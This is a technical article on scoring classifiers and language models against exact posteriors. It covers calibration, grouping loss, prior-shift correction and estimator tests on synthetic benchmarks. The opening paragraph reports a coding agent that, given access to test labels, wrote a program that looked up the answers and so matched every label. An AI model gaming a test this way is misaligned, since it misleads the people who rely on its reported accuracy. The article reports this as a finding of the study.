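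Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with a coding agent that wrote programs to classify their memos. When the agent had access to the test labels, one of its programs for the credit-default world looked up the answers. It matched 100% of the labels, but its expected accuracy was 96.1%, below the best possible 97.5%. Without access to the labels, the agent found the rule of the secret-leak world from 50 example memos and wrote a program with the highest possible expected accuracy, 98.1%, although it matched only 97.8% of the labels.

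To calculate the exact calibration error, one uses each group's average exact posterior instead of its share of labels. If the network's outputs are continuous, one must still group similar outputs into bins or fit a recalibrator on separate data. Binning hides some of the calibration loss, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that it inflates the grouping loss, but calculating the posterior error doesn't require it.

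Scoring against exact posteriors instead of sampled labels also requires fewer test cases. Suppose the overconfident two-score network has a posterior error of 0.072 nats after a correction with the true prior. With 1,000 test cases, the estimate of this error has a standard error of 0.003 nats using exact posteriors, but 0.012 nats using the loss on one sampled label per case. Sampled labels would require about 18 times as many cases to reach the same standard error as exact posteriors.

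### Zero calibration error with a large posterior error

A calibrated model can still be far from the posterior, and exact posteriors let us measure how far. In an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, two equally common kinds of input have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A model that outputs 0.5 for both has zero calibration error, but its posterior error is 0.368 nats, all of which is grouping loss.

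High accuracy does not rule out this problem. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a calibrated classifier with the best possible accuracy whose output differs from the true probability for every input. For instance, an output of 0.7 could cover equal numbers of inputs with true probabilities of 0.55 and 0.85. The classifier predicts the more likely class for both, but its posterior error averages 0.055 nats over these inputs.

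For real data, Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated a lower bound on the grouping loss by dividing inputs with similar scores into regions and comparing class frequencies between the regions. They found grouping loss in pretrained image and language networks, notably after distribution shifts. A network's probabilities can therefore remain far from the posterior even after calibration and the change of prior are done correctly.

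A network with a small posterior error cannot have a large average calibration error. With two classes, an inequality that Dai and colleagues use implies that the average calibration error is at most the square root of half the posterior error, so a posterior error of 0.02 nats guarantees an average calibration error of at most 0.1.

### A test protocol

To test a prior correction, one can proceed as follows:

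1. Train the network on data with one class prior, and hold out some source data for calibration.
2. Draw test inputs with a different class prior but the same p(x|y), and recalculate their exact posteriors with the new prior.
3. Score the raw outputs, the outputs corrected with the true prior, and the outputs corrected with a prior that EM estimates from the unlabelled test inputs.
4. Calibrate the network with BCTS on the held-out data, and score the same three versions again.
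5. For comparison, score a model that gives every input the target prior.

The last model ignores the input, and its posterior error equals the mutual information between input and class. A network with a larger error gives worse probabilities than this model.

The treatment of outputs that are exactly zero also has to be decided in advance, because they make the posterior error infinite whenever the true probability is above zero. Replacing them with a small number keeps the error finite, but its size then depends on the number chosen. For an input with a true probability of 0.3, lowering the replacement from 0.001 to 0.000001 adds 2.1 nats to the error. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* used 0.000001 when calibrating Jev, and other choices changed the ECE after temperature scaling by up to 3.1 percentage points.

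### The protocol on the two-score example

Suppose the overconfident two-score network moves from a balanced population to one with 10% positives. The correct probabilities are then 0.308 for the 26% of cases with the high score and 0.027 for the rest. Assume that all inputs with the same score have the same posterior, and that the data are unlimited:

| Outputs | High score | Low score | Posterior error (nats) | Calibration error | Expected accuracy |
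|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.363 | 0.188 | 80% |
| Corrected with the EM prior (22.8%) | 0.825 | 0.018 | 0.170 | 0.141 | 80% |
| Corrected with the true prior (10%) | 0.640 | 0.007 | 0.072 | 0.101 | 80% |
| Calibrated, not corrected | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.248 | 0.256 | 80% |
| Calibrated, then corrected with either prior | 0.308 | 0.027 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 10% for every case | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.073 | 0 | 90% |

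Correcting the raw outputs with the prior estimated by EM removes 0.192 nats. Using the true prior instead removes another 0.099 nats, which EM leaves because overconfidence biases its estimate. The last 0.072 nats come from overconfidence in the outputs themselves, and only calibration removes them.

These amounts depend on the order of the steps. Calibrating first removes 0.115 nats and leaves 0.248, the error a perfect source posterior would have after this shift. The prior correction then removes the remaining error. After calibration, EM finds the correct prior of 10%, so knowing the true prior has no further benefit.

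Without calibration, correcting the network's outputs with the true prior makes them barely better than a model that gives every case 10%, and correcting with the EM prior makes them much worse than that model. Expected accuracy does not change with the improvement from 0.363 to 0.072 nats, because the high score stays above 0.5. Calibration error is also misleading here, because it is higher for the calibrated but uncorrected outputs than for the raw ones, even though the calibrated outputs have lower posterior error.

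The direction of the errors helps identify their cause. Berta and colleagues divide calibration error into overconfidence and underconfidence in the more likely class. For the calibrated but uncorrected outputs, each contributes 0.128, because a wrong prior causes errors in both directions. After correction with the true prior but without calibration, all the remaining error is overconfidence.

A user who knows the target prior can detect this problem without labels. Correct probabilities must average to the target prior of 10%, but those in the third row average 17%. If label shift holds, a gap this large means the source outputs were not calibrated. The same comparison can't reveal the problem when EM estimates the prior, because EM stops when the average of the corrected outputs equals its estimate.

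With real data, neither the calibrator nor the estimated prior would be perfect. A prior estimated from 1,000 target cases has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. Being off by that much would leave an error of about 0.002 nats, which is small compared with the error from skipping calibration.

Grouping loss could leave more error. Suppose the high score covers two kinds of input that are equally common in the source population, with posteriors of 0.9 and 0.7. In the target population, their posteriors are 0.50 and 0.21, but calibration followed by the prior correction gives both 0.308. The posterior error is 0.012 nats instead of zero, and no further adjustment of the scores can reduce it.

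### Changed priors on generated animal images

*Beyond the Loss Curve* includes an experiment with changed priors on its generated images of cats, dogs and wild animals. ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on photographs, received 5,000 of these images for training, a fifth of which served as validation data. The class shares ranged from equal to 70%, 20% and 10%. The test set was always the same 2,000 images with balanced classes. Other training sets had random noise added to the pixels, whose values run from −1 to 1. The table gives averages over three runs:

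| Class shares in training (%) | Standard deviation of the noise | KL from balanced class shares (nats) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 0.000 | 97.67% |
| 40, 35, 25 | 0 | 0.018 | 97.58% |
| 50, 30, 20 | 0 | 0.070 | 97.45% |
| 60, 25, 15 | 0 | 0.158 | 97.40% |
| 70, 20, 10 | 0 | 0.293 | 97.38% |
| Balanced | 0.10 | 0.000 | 95.70% |
| Balanced | 0.15 | 0.000 | 76.92% |

The most uneven class shares lowered accuracy by 0.28 percentage points, or about six test images. The strongest noise lowered it by about 21 points, although the result varied widely between runs. The networks trained with that noise still classified 98% of their noisy validation images correctly, so they had learned to recognise noisy images but often failed on clean ones.

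The paper concludes that the type of shift matters more than its size, and says that the strongest noise causes a KL divergence comparable to that caused by the uneven classes. But the KL formula in its appendix uses only class frequencies, so noise does not affect the result. The comparison therefore doesn't show that noise does more damage per nat, and the reported lack of correlation between KL and accuracy has the same flaw.

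The class shares have little effect, as expected when classes hardly overlap. Moving from equal shares to 70%, 20% and 10% changes the odds between any two classes by a factor of at most 7, which can change a prediction only if the correct class is less than 7 times as likely as another. At the reported Bayes error of 0.23%, so few images are this ambiguous that a network with a perfect training posterior would lose at most 1.4 points of accuracy.

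The experiment reports accuracy but not posterior error, although exact posteriors make it possible to calculate both. The posterior error might not have shown much either. Given the reported average entropy of 0.012 nats, the change of prior would add at most about 0.01 nats of error for a network with a perfect training posterior. That is less than the 0.033 nats of error that a smaller network trained on 10,000 balanced images had without any shift.

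### Posterior error, ECE and soft labels

The paper does report posterior error for networks trained on balanced classes. The table compares ResNet-18, the smaller network, with a vision transformer, both on the animal images:

| Posterior error (nats) by number of training images | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
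| Vision transformer | 0.131 | 0.141 | 0.099 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

ResNet-18's error fell to a sixth of its original value, while the transformer's hardly improved. (These are distances from the smoothed posteriors described in the previous section, so the smoothing may account for part of them.)

Log loss is posterior error plus the entropy, which is the same for every model, so the two must fall by the same number of nats. Yet the paper says that posterior error keeps falling after log loss has levelled off. It also says that ResNet-18 and the transformer end with similar log losses, but adding the entropy of 0.012 nats to their posterior errors gives log losses of 0.038 and 0.129 nats.

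ECE also fell with more training data, but at a different rate from posterior error. The paper presents this as evidence that calibration and closeness to the posterior are different. They are different, but the rates alone don't prove it, because the two measures scale differently. For small errors, posterior error, measured as KL, grows roughly with the square of the error in the probability, while ECE grows in proportion to it. If every error halved, ECE would halve but posterior error would fall to about a quarter.

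Another experiment trained networks on the full posterior of each image (soft labels) instead of only its most likely class. Soft labels gave higher accuracy for four of the five training set sizes between 100 and 5,000 images, by up to about one percentage point. The resulting ECE was 0.018, which the paper calls near-perfect. A network that was always completely certain and had an accuracy of 97.7%, which ResNet-18 reached on these images, would have an ECE of 0.023. Such a low ECE is therefore weak evidence of how well a network learned the posteriors, and posterior error would have been a better test.

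### Sixteen language models on ProbabilityBench

Dai and colleagues compared eight typed decision models with eight language models that generate text. Each world had 900 test memos, all from the middle of the three difficulty levels.

GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest posterior error for peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest for secret leaks and credit defaults. Both cost $2 per million input tokens. Perplexity Decider, a decision model, was the cheapest in every world at $0.02. Decision models accounted for 10 of the 14 results that no other model beat on both price and accuracy.

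Two models also answered with between 0 and 50 examples, instead of only 25. On the peer-review memos, Jev's posterior error fell from 0.248 nats with no examples to 0.203 with 50. The error of GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Terra, rose from 0.199 to 0.411. Giving every paper the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% would be perfectly calibrated and have a posterior error of 0.358 nats, so Luna's probabilities with 50 examples were worse on average than this constant. Luna's results varied considerably between worlds and between sets of memos. On credit defaults, more examples helped both models.

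Dai and colleagues limited all outputs to between 0.001 and 0.999 to avoid infinite errors. This changed 1,149 of the 42,300 probabilities in the comparison of 16 models. DeepSeek V4 Flash produced 731 of those, so its score depends most on the chosen limits. The examples and test memos had the same class prior, so the comparison does not show how well these models adapt to a new one.

### Testing the estimators

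Known posteriors also let researchers test the methods used when posteriors are unknown. Dai and colleagues first tried two standard estimators of the Bayes error, which are based on how often a case and its nearest neighbours have different labels. Even with 4,000 cases, the estimated range often lay entirely above the true value. An estimate that is too high can make a model seem close to the best possible when it could still improve.

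They also tested estimates of multicalibration, which requires calibration within many subgroups as well as overall. They used about 50 subgroups per world, such as papers of one type or companies in one sector. The estimated error was positive at every sample size even for the exact posteriors, because the measure takes the largest gap over all subgroups and bins, and chance always produces some gap.

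A third test, on data with several labels per input, showed that a model can predict repeated labels well without matching the true probabilities. If an input has a true probability of 0.5 and two independent labels, the observed share of positive labels is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 a quarter of the time and 0.5 otherwise, so it is 0.25 away from the truth on average. With 50 labels, the average distance is still 0.056. In the credit-default world with two labels per input, a fitted model matched the distribution of observed shares to within 0.017 but was 0.144 away from the distribution of true probabilities.

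Berta and colleagues tested calibration estimators on tasks where the class frequencies are known for each output but not for each input. These tasks can therefore be used to measure calibration loss but not grouping loss.

### Studies with known probabilities and a changed prior

Simulations of rebalancing usually don't measure posterior error. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues, for example, reported the AUC and the calibration intercept. A model that predicted the correct prior for everyone would have an intercept of zero, even if its individual posteriors were wrong.

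*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) simulates 100,000 cases with 2 or 10 classes, where one class makes up 90%, and calculates posteriors from the exact likelihoods. One set of posteriors uses the correct prior, and the other wrongly assigns the 90% to a different class. No network is trained, so all the excess loss comes from the wrong prior. By the KL identity, this excess can reach 1.76 nats with two classes and 3.91 with ten.

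Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, come closer to the full protocol. They simulated data with known outcome probabilities, averaging about 0.2%, 2% and 11%, and calculated the probabilities a model should learn after undersampling to roughly balanced classes. They then compared the analytic prior correction with several calibrators on simulated models, including a perfect one and others with outputs too close to 0.5, outputs too close to 0 and 1, or random errors. These models were formulas rather than trained networks, so the study doesn't cover the ranking errors that networks make when they have few examples of a class.

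Phelps and colleagues prove that Platt scaling in its original form, which fits a logistic curve to the predicted probabilities, cannot correct even a perfect model after undersampling. The right correction adds a constant to the log-odds, which a linear function of the probability cannot reproduce. Using a linear function of the log-odds instead, as BCTS does, solves this problem.

BCTS doesn't fully correct their overconfident model, because the temperature needed varies with the probability. Where the correct probability for the undersampled data is 0.60, the model outputs 0.73, which takes a temperature of 2.5 to correct. Where the correct probability is 0.99, the required temperature is only 1.07. For models that neither Platt scaling nor BCTS can correct, Phelps and colleagues recommend fitting a smooth curve to the log-odds, which performed well across their settings. But their calibration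 sets had at least 100,000 cases, and a hospital with a few hundred labelled patients could not fit such a curve reliably.
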